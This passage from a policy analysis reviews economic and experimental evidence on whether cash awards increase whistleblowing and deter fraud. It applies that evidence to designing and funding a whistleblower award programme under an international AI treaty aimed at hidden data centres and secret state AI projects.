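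Governments also have no reason to pay more for a tip than it is worth to them. In the earlier example of a hidden cluster, the tip was worth $50 million. In a programme that pays one claimant in five, after seven years, the award would have to be $84 million to cover an engineer's $5 million loss after tax, so the governments would be better off without the tip. A programme that pays half its claimants within two years could get the same engineer to report for $26 million.

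## Whether rewards increase reporting and detection in real programmes

All these calculations assume that a larger award makes people more likely to report. Economists have tested this mainly in cases where American companies cheated the government or their own shareholders.

Suppose an AI award programme receives 500 tips in its first year, up from 100 the year before awards began. More people are reporting, but most of the extra tips could be rumours. Even if the tips are better, inspectors may not find many more violations, because satellites might have spotted the same sites anyway. Exposing more violations also doesn't necessarily deter people from committing them. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* makes a similar point about the SEC, whose growing totals of tips and awards don't prove that its programme deters fraud.

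Nobody can count the violations that stay hidden, even if an agency counts its tips. Researchers therefore compare industries, courts or companies where awards happened to be larger or easier to get with those where they were smaller or harder to get.

### Who exposed fraud at large American companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. The three economists read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the fraud to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company itself, such as an employee, journalist, auditor or regulator.

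Employees in health care had a much better chance of an award than most, because hospitals and their suppliers get much of their revenue from the government and fraud there often allows a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41%), but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for government regulation and the number of management layers in each industry.

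The awards were large enough to matter. Whistleblowers in three of the qui tam suits had already received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Still, the comparison rests on seven cases. If someone else had exposed three of them first, the health-care figure would fall to 24%. Some insiders in the industry also had reasons other than money to talk. Weston Smith, a vice president who exposed the fraud at the hospital company HealthSouth, was trying to limit his own legal liability and filed no lawsuit that could have earned him money.

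The study also covers only frauds that somebody exposed. It suggests that awards lead employees to expose a larger share of the known cases, but someone else might have exposed some of those frauds a little later anyway.

Dyck and colleagues looked for a flood of false accusations and didn't find one. In health care, 13 of 30 shareholder lawsuits (43%) were dismissed or settled for small sums, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) elsewhere. This is a weak test because shareholders' lawyers brought those suits, so the figures would not include worthless tips from employees.

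The same data can be used for a rough test of legal protection without money. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned listed companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud, but it offered no award. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds (18%) before the law and 5 of 38 (13%) afterwards. Auditors became much more active in the same period, and five cases are too few to prove that protection failed. But the result is discouraging for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which also offers protection without an award.

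### What happened when courts raised the likely award

A better test would change only the size of the award. Three American appeals courts unintentionally came close to doing this. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in qui tam suits it had not joined. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit allowed damages above the amount in the original complaint, and in 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages. Each ruling made a suit more valuable to the whistleblower, but only in that circuit.

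*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012 to compare the affected courts with the rest of the country before and after each ruling. The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The average court received only about three a year, so the increase is one extra suit per court every four or five years.

The suits also seem to have improved. The Justice Department investigated them for 36.5% longer on average, which may mean that fewer were obviously hopeless, although complicated suits also take longer. The share of suits the department joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percentage points. The rise in settlements is stronger evidence of quality, because a defendant has little reason to pay to settle a worthless claim that the government has declined to support.

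Together, the changes imply very roughly a quarter more settled suits in an average court, up from about one every two years. This is some evidence that reports increased and improved, and that more violations were detected.

Dey and colleagues found no drop in suits elsewhere, which suggests that whistleblowers had not just moved their suits to the more generous courts. To check whether the government had become keener on these cases, they also looked at suits that the Justice Department brought on its own. Those changed much less, so the whistleblowers' behaviour probably explains most of the effect.

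This is the best of the studies on reporting, but it relies on only three rulings, which could influence only potential whistleblowers who heard about them, usually from a lawyer. It also compares larger awards with smaller ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of creating an award programme where none exists. That effect could be much larger, or smaller if few people hear about the programme.

Larger awards did not make employees less likely to warn their employer before suing. This is reassuring, given the economic models in which awards encourage people to keep quiet and report later. However, problems that employees and managers fixed between themselves never became lawsuits, so the study can't show whether such fixes became rarer.

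Dey and colleagues also tracked as many as 1,168 whistleblowers after their suits. Companies had fired 37% of the employees who first raised the problem internally. Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, the average gap before the next job was 1.1 years, and 52% found a job at least as good as the old one. In the long run, whistleblowers earned about $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues. This estimate uses the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, so it could easily miss a large loss by someone who didn't move house.

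The average whistleblower could expect an award of about $140,000, after allowing for the high chance of getting nothing, which would cover 21 years of the lost income. It would cover less than six months for the AI engineer in the earlier example, who earns $307,000 a year less after leaving the industry. The study therefore shows how people on ordinary salaries respond to awards that roughly match their losses, so it is better evidence of how a data-centre electrician would respond than of how a senior researcher would.

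### How much Medicare fraud the lawsuits stopped

After a whistleblower exposes one company, others using the same scheme may stop. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) tried to measure how much money this saved Medicare. The journal version appeared in September 2025.

Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. For three of the four types of fraud, he built a comparison from other kinds of medical spending that had grown in a similar way, sometimes in different years. For the fourth, unnecessary hospital admissions, he used hospitals in states without defendants. The estimated saving is the gap between the comparison and actual spending over the next five years. He also counted the cost of any other treatment patients switched to.

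| Type of fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years | Saving per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims for unusually expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.90 |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Overnight stays for a spinal procedure that didn't need them | $214 million | $281 million | $1.30 |
| Unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.10 |
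| **Total** | **$1.9 billion** | **$18.9 billion** | **$9.90** |

More than nine-tenths of the saving comes from the first row. Medicare pays hospitals extra for patients whose treatment is unusually expensive, and some hospitals had manipulated their reported costs to qualify. These payments were about $500 million a month when a whistleblower sued the hospital chain Tenet in November 2002, and they then fell by more than half. But Medicare also tightened its formula for the payments in 2003, so the lawsuits didn't cause the whole fall. Officials may have changed the formula partly because of the scandal, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

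The other three types of fraud together produced savings of about $1.5 billion on settlements of just under $1 billion, a respectable return but far less striking than the headline figure. The estimated saving on all four types also falls from $18.9 billion to $5.6 billion if spending is assumed to have stayed flat without the lawsuits instead of continuing to rise.

A successful case can have no deterrent effect, as happened with Botox. Its manufacturer, Allergan, paid $600 million in a case over promoting the drug for unapproved uses, including headaches. About two months later, regulators approved it for migraines, and doctors could keep prescribing it.

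Leder-Luis chose the largest cases he could trace in Medicare's records, and they account for only about 7% of the money from health-care whistleblower settlements. Most suits achieve much less, and nearly two-thirds of those in health care recover nothing. But he puts the public cost of all the health-care suits filed in 2018 at less than $108.5 million, so even a small part of the estimated saving would justify them.

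The study measures what happened after whistleblowers sued, but it doesn't estimate how many would have come forward without an award, or how soon government auditors would have found the same frauds. Leder-Luis suggests that automated checks of billing data might detect some of the frauds that whistleblowers report.

His findings also show a flaw in basing awards on past losses. Most of the benefit came from preventing fraud, but whistleblowers received a share of the money already lost. An AI award programme with the same formula would pay an engineer least for the most useful report, one that reveals a hidden data centre before anyone has trained a model in it.

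### Whether companies cheat less when employees can earn awards

Rewards might also make companies behave better before anyone reports them. The SEC's programme, which began in 2011, is hard to study because it covered almost every listed American company at once, leaving no obvious comparison group.

Berger and Lee based their comparison on state law. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false-claims laws that could cover financial fraud. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, defrauding the shareholders could count as defrauding the state, and an employee could sue for an award. Companies whose shareholders included such a fund already faced this risk before 2011, so the SEC's awards were a bigger change for other companies.

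Berger and Lee estimated each company's risk of fraud with the F-score, a measure based on patterns in a company's accounts that have often accompanied manipulation. After 2011 the risk fell by 12–22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to those that state laws already covered. The state laws had reduced it by 11.5%, and by more where they offered whistleblowers stronger financial incentives. These laws also protect whistleblowers from retaliation, but if that protection alone had reduced the risk, the money on offer should have made no difference.

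Berger and Lee cite an estimate that about 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time. A 17% reduction would lower that to 9.3%, or 19 fewer companies in every thousand.

The main weakness is the F-score, which measures how suspicious accounts look rather than fraud itself. Managers who fear whistleblowers might commit less fraud or just hide it better. It's unclear how many managers knew that a distant state's pension fund exposed them to lawsuits. The study is good evidence that companies changed their accounts in response to awards, but weaker evidence that fraud fell by as much as the score suggests.

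*Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?* (Zhu and Wiedman, 2017) studies the same programme using a different measure, based on accruals. Accruals are amounts that a company records before any cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. Managers can inflate profits by recording too many of them. The study uses a company's cash flows, revenue and equipment to estimate its normal level of accruals, and treats the rest as a warning sign of inflated profits.

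*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), a research summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports the deterrent effect stated in its title. This supports Berger and Lee, but less than a fully independent test would, because both studies examine the same law and infer misconduct from company accounts. Dodd-Frank also changed many other financial rules at about the same time.

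The parties to an AI agreement could make its award programme easier to evaluate by introducing it in stages. Some countries could offer awards a year or two before others, or awards could cover chip smuggling first and illegal training runs later. Inspectors could then use random checks, which don't depend on tips, to compare violations with and without awards. If they found fewer hidden chips where awards were available, that would be much better evidence of deterrence than a rise in tips.

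### The British argument over paying whistleblowers

Britain's financial regulators considered awards in 2014 and rejected them. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority told Parliament that they had found no empirical evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports. They thought a programme would be complicated and expensive to run, would benefit only the few people whose information led to a fine, and might encourage malicious reports or undermine companies' own reporting systems. They preferred to make companies improve those systems.

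The regulators were right that the evidence was thin at the time, but they went too far in saying there was none, since the health-care comparison by Dyck and colleagues was already available. Most of the stronger studies came later.

Those studies answer some of the objections better than others. Dey and colleagues found no shift away from internal reporting, and Leder-Luis found that the public costs were small. The regulators' point about who benefits still holds, because most whistleblowers never receive an award and need protection anyway. The worry about malicious reports is only partly answered. A qui tam whistleblower normally needs a lawyer willing to take the case, which filters out many bad claims before the government sees them, but a programme that accepts tips through a website has no such filter.

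*Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, by the economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo, argues that the evidence did not support the regulators' objections. Their short survey of the research, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, describes the results on new information, deterrence and administrative costs as "rather encouraging". It suggests that evidence had been scarce because most of the programmes were so new.

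British policy has since moved towards awards, beginning with agencies outside financial regulation. In 2023 the competition authority raised its maximum award for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made the larger change. It already paid some informants, but Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025) describes those awards as typically small, with unclear criteria and no link to the tax recovered. They totalled only about £1 million in the 2023/24 tax year.

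Tax Journal's *HMRC's whistleblower reward scheme* (2025) reported the government's plan for a new scheme inspired by American and Canadian programmes. The scheme opened in November 2025. According to HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, whistleblowers can receive 15–30% of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest, if their information brings in at least £1.5 million. A whistleblower in the smallest qualifying case would therefore receive £225,000–450,000, and three to five such awards would exceed the total HMRC paid in rewards in 2023/24.

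The percentages match those of the American tax programme, and Newsroom America's *IRS Says It Helped Set Up UK Whistleblower Reward Scheme* (2026) reports that the IRS shared its expertise. But HMRC keeps full discretion over whether to pay. It also refuses awards to anonymous whistleblowers, to civil servants who learned the information at work, and to anyone legally barred from disclosing it. The last two exclusions would suit an AI programme poorly, as would the wildlife agencies' ban on awards to foreign officials.

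Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* warns that opportunistic or vexatious reports could strain HMRC's capacity to investigate. The first year of HMRC's reward scheme provides little evidence of whether it works, because HMRC pays only after it has collected the tax and resolved the case, which can take years.

Researchers might eventually be able to use the £1.5 million threshold to test whether the strengthened scheme increases reporting. The older scheme still covers smaller cases, according to HMRC's *New support materials for Strengthened Reward Scheme for informants*, so researchers could check whether tips about frauds just above the threshold increase faster than tips about those just below it. They would have to allow for whistleblowers exaggerating the amounts.

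### Why the results may not carry over to a secret state project

The American results should apply reasonably well to a chip reseller or an AI developer that a regulator can fine, but a state project differs from these cases at almost every step between the award and the result.

Deterrence in the company studies depends on managers tightening controls because they fear a fine. In a state project, the people who could tighten the controls are the ones who ordered the violation. They might still fear how other countries would respond to exposure, but none of these studies measures how that kind of threat affects a government.

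A tip about a company is also easier to turn into proof than a tip about a state. After a qui tam suit is filed, the Justice Department investigates for more than a year on average and can demand documents and interview witnesses. A treaty body might have one short inspection, if the accused state allows it. Awards could therefore bring in better tips without leading to more confirmed violations.

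The 6.9% increase in suits came from people who could safely consult a lawyer and whose employers, such as hospitals, had not chosen them for political loyalty. An engineer in a state laboratory may be much less likely to report. If that engineer's chance of reporting were 1%, the same proportional increase would raise it to only 1.07%.

Small chances can add up, however, because one person is enough to expose a secret project. Suppose 50 people know about the project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 39%. If an award raised each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 64%. If the award raised each person's chance by only 6.9%, to about 1.07%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 42%.

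The weakest assumption in this calculation is independence, because a state's screening and surveillance lower everyone's chance of reporting at once. If the state cut the group to ten people with a 0.1% chance each, doubling that chance would raise the probability of at least one report only from about 1% to 2%.

A treaty body would also be slow to find out whether its awards were working. Dey and colleagues needed thousands of lawsuits to detect a modest effect, but there may never be more than a handful of secret state AI projects. Several years without a tip could mean that no state is cheating, or that nobody who knows about the cheating dares to report it.

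## Experiments and case studies on money and moral motives

The formula for an engineer's decision to report adds the value of the award to *M*, the value the engineer places on doing the right thing. This assumes that offering money doesn't change *M*, but the offer could lower it. An engineer who would have reported out of conscience might decide not to because accepting $10 million would feel like selling the information. Economists call this displacement of a moral motive by a financial one "crowding out."

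Court records can't show whether money displaces moral motives, because they leave out everyone who stayed silent and seldom reveal why the others came forward. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) reviews the other methods researchers use, which range from surveys about hypothetical wrongdoing to games played for small sums.

### Surveys and laboratory games

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, surveyed a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. Participants imagined discovering fraud by their employer. The law in the story varied and might protect whistleblowers, require them to report, fine them for silence, or pay them a small or large reward. People with a strong inner motive to report gave similar answers whatever the law. People with a weak one were most willing to report when the law offered a large reward or threatened a fine. In some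 cases the offer of money made people less willing to report, as displacement would predict.

The survey measures only what people expect to do, and participants seem to have overestimated their own willingness to report, since they thought they would report more often than others would. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, also considered the differences between the laws too small and inconclusive to guide policy, so they tested similar incentives in a game played for real money.

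The 505 participants at a German university played in groups of five, and each started with 100 points, worth €5. One player could choose an unfair split, which gave 20 extra points each to himself or herself and a second player, took 40 from a third and left the other two unchanged. Three players saw the choice and could report it to the fifth, who could then deduct points from the first player. Reporting cost 6 points, or 30 cents. The table shows the share of witnesses willing to report.

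| Incentive | Witnesses who gained | Witnesses unaffected | Witnesses who lost | All witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| Instruction to report, no penalty | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
| Reward of 10 points | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| Reward of 50 points | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Fine of 10 points for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

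The rewards increased reporting overall, even if they displaced some moral motive. Even the smaller reward, worth 20 cents after the cost of reporting, more than doubled the overall reporting rate. Most of the increase came from witnesses who had gained from the unfair split or been unaffected by it. Those who had lost points mostly reported without a reward, so a reward could add less. However, the figure for each type of witness is based on only 15–18 people. The culprit was also an anonymous stranger, so participants had less loyalty to overcome than an employee would.

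Fines for silence worked at least as well as rewards, but an authority can only fine people who it knows kept quiet. A fine would also give an engineer who had hesitated for a month a reason never to come forward. An instruction to report, with no reward or fine attached, is more promising because an implementing law could include one at almost no cost.

To build some loyalty into their game, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, divided most of their 471 participants into small firms, where a manager and two employees first earned money together by solving puzzles. The manager could then enrich the firm by breaking the law, which took $1 from each of six people playing the public. Reporting the crime cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, the whistleblower received $5. In some sessions, members of the public could send the whistleblower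 a smiling or frowning face, and in some they knew that the crime cost them money.

| Setting | Willing to report without a reward | Willing to report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses, cannot send faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its losses, can send faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses, cannot send faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its losses, can send faces | 18% | 57% |

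Money raised reporting sharply in three of the four settings and had no effect in the fourth. The exception is hard to explain and may be partly due to chance, since each figure is based on only 20–34 employees. The public was also more likely to approve of whistleblowers who received rewards, the opposite of what we would expect if money displaced moral motives by making reporting shameful. Perhaps this is because a reward signals that society wants such reports.

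The prospect of being judged by the public seemed to discourage employees from reporting when the public didn't know about its own losses. This is a concern for an AI agreement, because few people can picture the harm from a training run that exceeds a FLOP limit. Keeping whistleblowers' names secret would spare them from having to explain that harm to a hostile public.

Employees in this game stated in advance what they would do if the manager broke the law. An employee actually reported a guilty manager in only 3 of 103 firms. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that people may decide differently when they have just seen a real offence.

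### A payment that reduced reporting

The best evidence of displacement comes from Afghan schools, where absent teachers are a serious problem. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin 2022) describes a phone survey, conducted with the Ministry of Education, that asked 2,040 employees at 151 schools about their colleagues' attendance. Some were offered money worth a few hours' pay for reporting absences. Some were told that the ministry might see their answers and punish absentees, while the others were promised that it would not see them.

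Fiorin found that when colleagues could face punishment, offering employees money reduced the share who reported a colleague's recent absence from 15.2% to 10.4%. When colleagues could not be punished, offering the same sum raised the share from 6.4% to 12.1%. Fiorin concludes that people dislike taking money for harming a colleague.

A later survey of school employees supports this explanation. About 42% thought unpaid reporting was wrong, but 69% had reservations about paid reporting. The money reduced reporting only at schools where most staff opposed paying for reports, and it did not make the reports less accurate.

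Wallmeier and Promann (2025) review this research in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* and find broad laboratory evidence that financial incentives increase reporting, with Fiorin's field experiment as the contrary result. The results may conflict because a student in the American game could cost a near-stranger $7, while an Afghan teacher could get a named colleague into trouble with the government.

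AI researchers who have worked together for years are more like the teachers. But a few hours' pay is far less than a $10 million award, and Fiorin does not rule out that a larger sum would have increased reporting. Revealing a data centre's location should feel less like betraying a friend than naming the person who built it, which is another reason to pay for information about facilities rather than people.

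### What moved real whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker studied 30 real cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They used interviews, news articles and academic sources to work out why each person had come forward. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and nearly three-quarters are American.

At least 26 of the 30 people (87%) seem to have had a moral motive, 10 (33%) a grudge and 8 (27%) a financial motive. Many had more than one motive. Money may have been the only motive in one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers. The ranges allow for cases where the evidence was unclear. Four people received death threats.

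Only four of the thirty used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% does not measure how well awards work.

The 87% also doesn't prove that conscience makes people report. Suppose 1,000 employees see wrongdoing and it troubles 800 of them morally. If 26 of those 800 report it, along with 4 of the other 200, then 87% of the whistleblowers have a moral motive. But 774 troubled employees stayed silent, and the troubled employees were only slightly more likely to report than the rest (3.3% against 2%). When a sample includes only people who reported, we can't tell whether a motive led them to report or is simply common among people who see wrongdoing. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about colleagues who kept quiet, but they found little information.

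Their sample is also limited to famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. The SEC protects whistleblowers' identities, so someone who sent it documents hoping for an award would probably never appear on a public list. Retaliation may be overrepresented because an employee who loses a job makes a better news story than one who keeps it, although the worst retaliation might stop a case from becoming known.

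Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues avoided some of these problems in 2010 by interviewing 26 people who had brought qui tam suits against drug companies. Beri and Baker report that the interviewees' top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though they could earn a share of any money recovered. Half described stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

These interviews are better evidence that people can keep a moral motive when they might receive a large award. But people who have sued for a share of a settlement have a reason to understate how much the money mattered. They could also have sincerely wanted justice and still have needed the award to take the risk.

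### Why the motive matters for policy

In 2009, Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur built an economic model of whistleblowing under different theories of why people report, and found that the best policy depends on the motive. According to Schmolke and Utikal, the model covers how readily an authority should respond to tips and how heavily it should punish violators.

Suppose three engineers are deciding whether to report a project. One wants only a clear conscience, which sending the tip provides whatever happens next. Another wants to stop the project and has little reason to take the risk if inspectors are unlikely to come. The third has a grudge against the manager and becomes keener to report as the penalty grows. Hiring more inspectors would help persuade the engineer who wants to stop the project, while raising fines would appeal most to the one with the grudge, who may also be the most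 likely to exaggerate.

Many people seem to want their reports to lead to action. In the Afghan schools, unpaid reporting rose from 6.4% to 15.2% when the ministry might act on it. At least 40% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their report.

Schmolke and Utikal found something similar in another game, with 364 participants and no rewards. Witnesses who had lost points were willing to report 76% of the time if the person receiving the report had also lost points and was therefore likely to punish the culprit, but only 41% of the time if that person had gained from the unfair split. An engineer may be similarly reluctant to send a tip to a government that benefits from the breach, so the treaty body should accept tips directly and publish what it did about them, without details that could identify anyone.

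### When a small award is worse than none

Suppose reporting would cost an engineer $5 million, but the engineer values doing the right thing at $5.5 million and so would report without payment. A new award programme makes reporting feel mercenary and lowers that value to $4.5 million. The engineer will now stay silent unless the award is worth at least $500,000 to them today.

With a 20% chance of payment after seven years and a 5% annual discount rate, an award must be about $3.5 million to be worth $500,000 today. An advertised award of $1 million would be worth only about $140,000 and would do harm.

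Those amounts are invented, and the evidence for such an effect is narrow. A net gain of 20 cents increased reporting in the German game, and the small Afghan payment worked when it couldn't hurt anyone, so small size alone doesn't explain the effect. In the model described by McCombs School of Business, rewards below a certain size fail to motivate people, but that is different from discouraging them. The risk is probably greatest when a programme that rarely pays offers a token award for a report that could ruin colleagues. Such a programme would do better to advertise protection and legal help, and leave out the money until it can pay reliably.

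Protection from retaliation can work well without an award. In Wallmeier and Promann's experiment, 147 students in Hamburg played managers who could embezzle money, employees who could report them, and third parties who bore the loss. The manager could later take money from the employee. When the rules barred managers from taking money from employees who reported, truthful reporting rose from 72% to 87% and embezzlement fell from 41% to 24%. When reports were also anonymous, truthful reporting was 89% and embezzlement was 8%.

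But employees also became more willing to accuse innocent managers, because the rules protected false reports as well as true ones. The rate rose from 13% to 31% with financial protection and to 54% when anonymity was added. An AI programme that replaced engineers' salaries would create a similar temptation, so it should stop paying if investigators find that an engineer made up a tip.

### Engineers who already think the risk is grave

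Some AI researchers believe that uncontrolled AI development could kill everyone, including them. Feldman and Lobel's finding that highly motivated people respond little to legal incentives plausibly applies to these researchers, as does the finding that most witnesses who had lost points reported without a reward. Schmolke and Utikal also describe Stikeleather's experiment on workplace theft, in which rewards increased reporting but benefited the employer less when people already felt morally obliged to report.

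But those witnesses had to give up only 30 cents. An engineer may be just as convinced and still be unable to give up $5 million or risk their family's right to stay in the country. Replacement pay, a lawyer and a secure visa could achieve much of what an award would for that engineer, probably with less risk of displacing moral motives. The programme could also let engineers give their awards to charity, although none of these experiments tested whether that would make payment more acceptable.

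Fear of AI can also discourage reporting. An engineer who thinks a rival country would build something worse may see the secret project as the safer option, and neither a legal duty nor a lawyer would change that belief.

An electrician or purchasing clerk at the same site may have no strong views about AI. Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that a large reward would matter much more to them. A programme can't know in advance who will discover a hidden data centre, so once it can pay reliably, it should advertise a substantial minimum award alongside the practical help.

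## Who funds the payouts

To pay reliably, a treaty programme must have the money when a claim succeeds, and it can't count on a fine to supply that money. Even an agency that collects billions of dollars in fines can run short. In 2021 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission owed one whistleblower nearly twice what its award fund held.

### How the SEC's fund fills and empties

The SEC's Investor Protection Fund fell from $362 million to $319 million in fiscal year 2025, even though the SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million that year. The balance fell by much less than the payments because the SEC deducts awards as soon as it owes them, so it had already deducted about $105 million of the payments before the year began. The fund also earned $16 million in interest.

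The SEC's whistleblower fund gained nothing from new sanctions that year. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC can add a sanction to the fund only if the money isn't going to victims and the fund's balance is no more than $300 million when the SEC collects it. The fund therefore stops taking in sanctions when its balance is above $300 million and starts again once awards have brought it back down.

This has worked well so far, although $300 million is not much more than the SEC's largest award. Global Relay's *SEC whistleblower awards in 2023* reports that one person received nearly $279 million that year. Another award of that size would take 88% of the money the fund held at the end of fiscal year 2025.

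### The award the CFTC could not cover

The CFTC's Customer Protection Fund follows the same rule, but with a threshold of $100 million. If the CFTC collects a $700 million fine while the fund holds $110 million, the whole fine goes to the Treasury. If a whistleblower later wins 30% of the fine, the CFTC owes $210 million, and the fund has only about half of that.

The CFTC anticipated this and asked GAO in 2017 what it should do. GAO's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission—Obligation of Amounts for Whistleblower Awards* (2020) concluded that the CFTC had to grant awards to everyone who qualified, even if the fund couldn't cover them, and could not reduce an award because the balance was low. But it could pay only as money came into the fund, and it could not use its ordinary budget or take old fines back from the Treasury.

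The CFTC's whistleblower office was in a worse position than the whistleblowers because its salaries came out of the same fund as their awards, and no law required the CFTC to keep the office open. If one award emptied the fund, the office might have to close. By 2021 officials were telling Congress they had begun to delay cases and might have to furlough staff, according to National Law Review's *Congress Extends Emergency Funding Fix CFTC Whistleblower Program*.

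In July 2021 Congress moved $10 million from the fund into a separate account for staff and other costs. Three months later the CFTC granted an award of nearly $200 million. The National Whistleblower Center says the award went to a Deutsche Bank insider who had exposed the manipulation of benchmark interest rates. The CFTC's *Whistleblower Program Customer Education Initiatives 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that the fund had about $101 million available just before the award and had received no money from sanctions in the previous year.

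The separate account kept the office open, but the whistleblower's award came from new fines. *Audit of the CFTC Customer Protection Fund Financial Statements* (Castillo, 2022) shows that the CFTC moved $398 million in fines into the fund in fiscal year 2022, which covered the award and left $302 million. That might not have been enough, because the CFTC was still reviewing 30 other claims that could have cost between nothing and $579 million.

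Congress has not fixed the underlying problem. It extended the separate account for running costs for short periods, one of which ended on 30 January 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Expenses, Customer Protection Fund*. A U.S. Senate bill, the *CFTC Whistleblower Protection and Program Improvement Act of 2026* (2026), would raise the threshold to $300 million and make that account permanent. The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) suggests the better rule of filling the fund according to pending claims, which no fixed threshold reflects.

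A treaty fund should keep its running costs in a separate account from the start. It should also copy the rule that officials can't cut an award because the balance is low. Otherwise, an engineer's award would depend on how much others had claimed the month before.

### The chips bill and the start-up problem

The chips bill would avoid the CFTC's timing problem. Under the text that the U.S. Senate passed, the Commerce Department would credit the fine from each whistleblower case to a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, except for any money that other laws reserve for victims. An award couldn't exceed 30% of the fine collected, so a typical case would bring in more than three times what the whistleblower could claim. The department could use the rest to review and investigate reports. Once it had paid every outstanding award, it could also spend the money on other export enforcement.

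At the end of each year, the Treasury would take whatever was left in the fund, except what the department expected to need for outstanding awards. The fund would therefore never build up a reserve. That is reasonable when each case brings in enough money to cover its own award, but a whistleblower could still have to wait for payment if the department's estimate was too low.

Grunewald argues that any programme of this kind has a start-up problem, because it needs fines to pay the staff who handle tips but needs tips to bring in the fines. Grunewald thinks BIS could overcome this because it already collects fines without a whistleblower programme.

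That answer does not fit the text the Senate later passed, under which only fines from whistleblower cases would go into the fund. The bill requires the department to pay the early costs from BIS's existing budget. Grunewald puts that budget at $191 million and notes that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia in 2025. BIS could probably afford a web portal and a few staff, but it might struggle to investigate a sudden rise in tips from Singapore and Malaysia.

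BIS would owe no awards until it had collected a fine. But a treaty programme might owe its first award to someone who exposed a state project, and collect no fine from the case, so its members would have to fund it before the first tip arrived.

### How large a reserve would a treaty fund need?

The programme's cost depends mostly on the rare large awards. Suppose it grants one award every two years on average, with four in five awards worth $10 million and one in five worth $100 million. The average cost would be $14 million a year, or $70 million over five years.

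A reserve of $70 million would still be far too small. If awards arrive independently of one another, the chance of exactly *k* awards in a period when the programme expects *m* is

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

The expected number of $100 million awards over five years, *m*, is 0.5. The chance of at least one is 39%, and the chance of two or more is 9%. The table combines these with the smaller awards.

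| Reserve at the start | Chance of running out within one year | Chance of running out within five years without new money |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 9.5% | 39% |
| $120 million | 0.5% | 19% |
| $200 million | 0.2% | 8% |
| $310 million | Under 0.1% | 0.9% |

If members reliably restore the reserve every year, $120 million is enough to keep the risk below 1%. If the fund has to survive five years without help, it needs about $310 million. The larger reserve is safer because governments are least likely to keep a promise to refill the fund just after an award has embarrassed one of them.

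The frequency of awards is a guess. If awards of both sizes came twice as often, the chance of exhausting $310 million within five years would rise from 0.9% to about 7.5%. Awards might also come in clusters, because one payout may encourage people at other secret projects to report.

Members would set aside the $310 million rather than spend it. At 4% interest, it would earn $12.4 million a year, which would cover most of the average cost of the awards. This is cheap for governments that would otherwise spend billions on satellites and inspectors. Deciding who should provide the money is harder.

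### Where the money could come from

The table compares five possible sources of money for a treaty fund.

| Source | Who could block a payment | Position after a $100 million award | Would it look neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly contributions from members | Any large member that withholds its share | Short of money until members pay again | Yes, if one formula applies to everyone |
| Deposits forfeited on breach | The bank holding them, or that bank's government | Solvent if the deposits are large enough | Yes, because the violator pays |
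| Levy on chip sales or developers | The few governments that collect it | Needs a reserve or a higher levy | Mostly |
| Money from a rival state | The rival, if its diplomacy changes | Solvent | No |
| Philanthropy | The donor, or the donor's government | Probably empty | Depends on the donor |

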